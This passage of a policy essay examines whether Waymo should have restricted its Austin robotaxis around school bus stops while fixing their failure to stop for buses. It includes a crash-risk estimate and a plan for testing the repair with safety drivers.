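Instead of repairing the function, a developer can narrow the operational design domain so that the car seldom needs it. Koopman argues that Waymo should have done this early on, treating stopped school buses as outside the domain until it could prove that its cars handled them. The cars could stay off the roads during school hours, as Austin asked, or avoid school bus stops around the times buses are due. The district publishes these times and has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016.

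Narrowing the operating domain works immediately, and outsiders can check it, even if nobody knows the cause of the problem. It would have reduced every kind of violation in Austin, including the one that followed a wrong answer from Michigan. In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it found out why its cars were entering roadworks, and it limited driving near areas likely to flood.

School buses are harder to avoid than freeways because they use ordinary streets and sometimes run late. The car will still meet some, so it needs a simple fallback, such as stopping for any stopped school bus regardless of its lights. Only a repair restores the full service or helps when a bus appears somewhere it isn't scheduled to be.

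Restrictions can also cause harm if passengers switch to human drivers. Suppose 200 cars in Austin each drive 60 miles during the hours the district named, a total of 12,000 miles a day. Waymo estimates that its cars avoid one serious crash every 4.9 million miles, so keeping them off the road at those hours would lead to one extra serious crash about every 408 school days. At 1.5 violations a week, the cars would illegally pass about 122 buses in that time. The restriction would prevent more serious harm than it caused if more than one violation in 122 seriously injured a child. The actual share is unknown, because although no injuries were reported from Austin's 24 violations, that sample is only large enough to rule out a share above about one in eight.

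This is a reason to keep the restriction small. Avoiding a few streets for a few minutes loses far fewer miles than parking the fleet for eight hours a day, and it would prevent many of the same violations. Such a small restriction is also hard to refuse under the practicability test while the repair is unproven.

A fleet that avoids school buses cannot gather the encounters needed to show that the repair works. The company can send a few cars with safety drivers to the streets the others avoid, and count each time a driver has to intervene as a recurrence of the fault. If 20 such cars each meet ten stopped buses a day, they will reach 3,000 encounters in 15 school days and 30,000 in 150. The company should decide before the cars set out which total it will require to lift the restriction.
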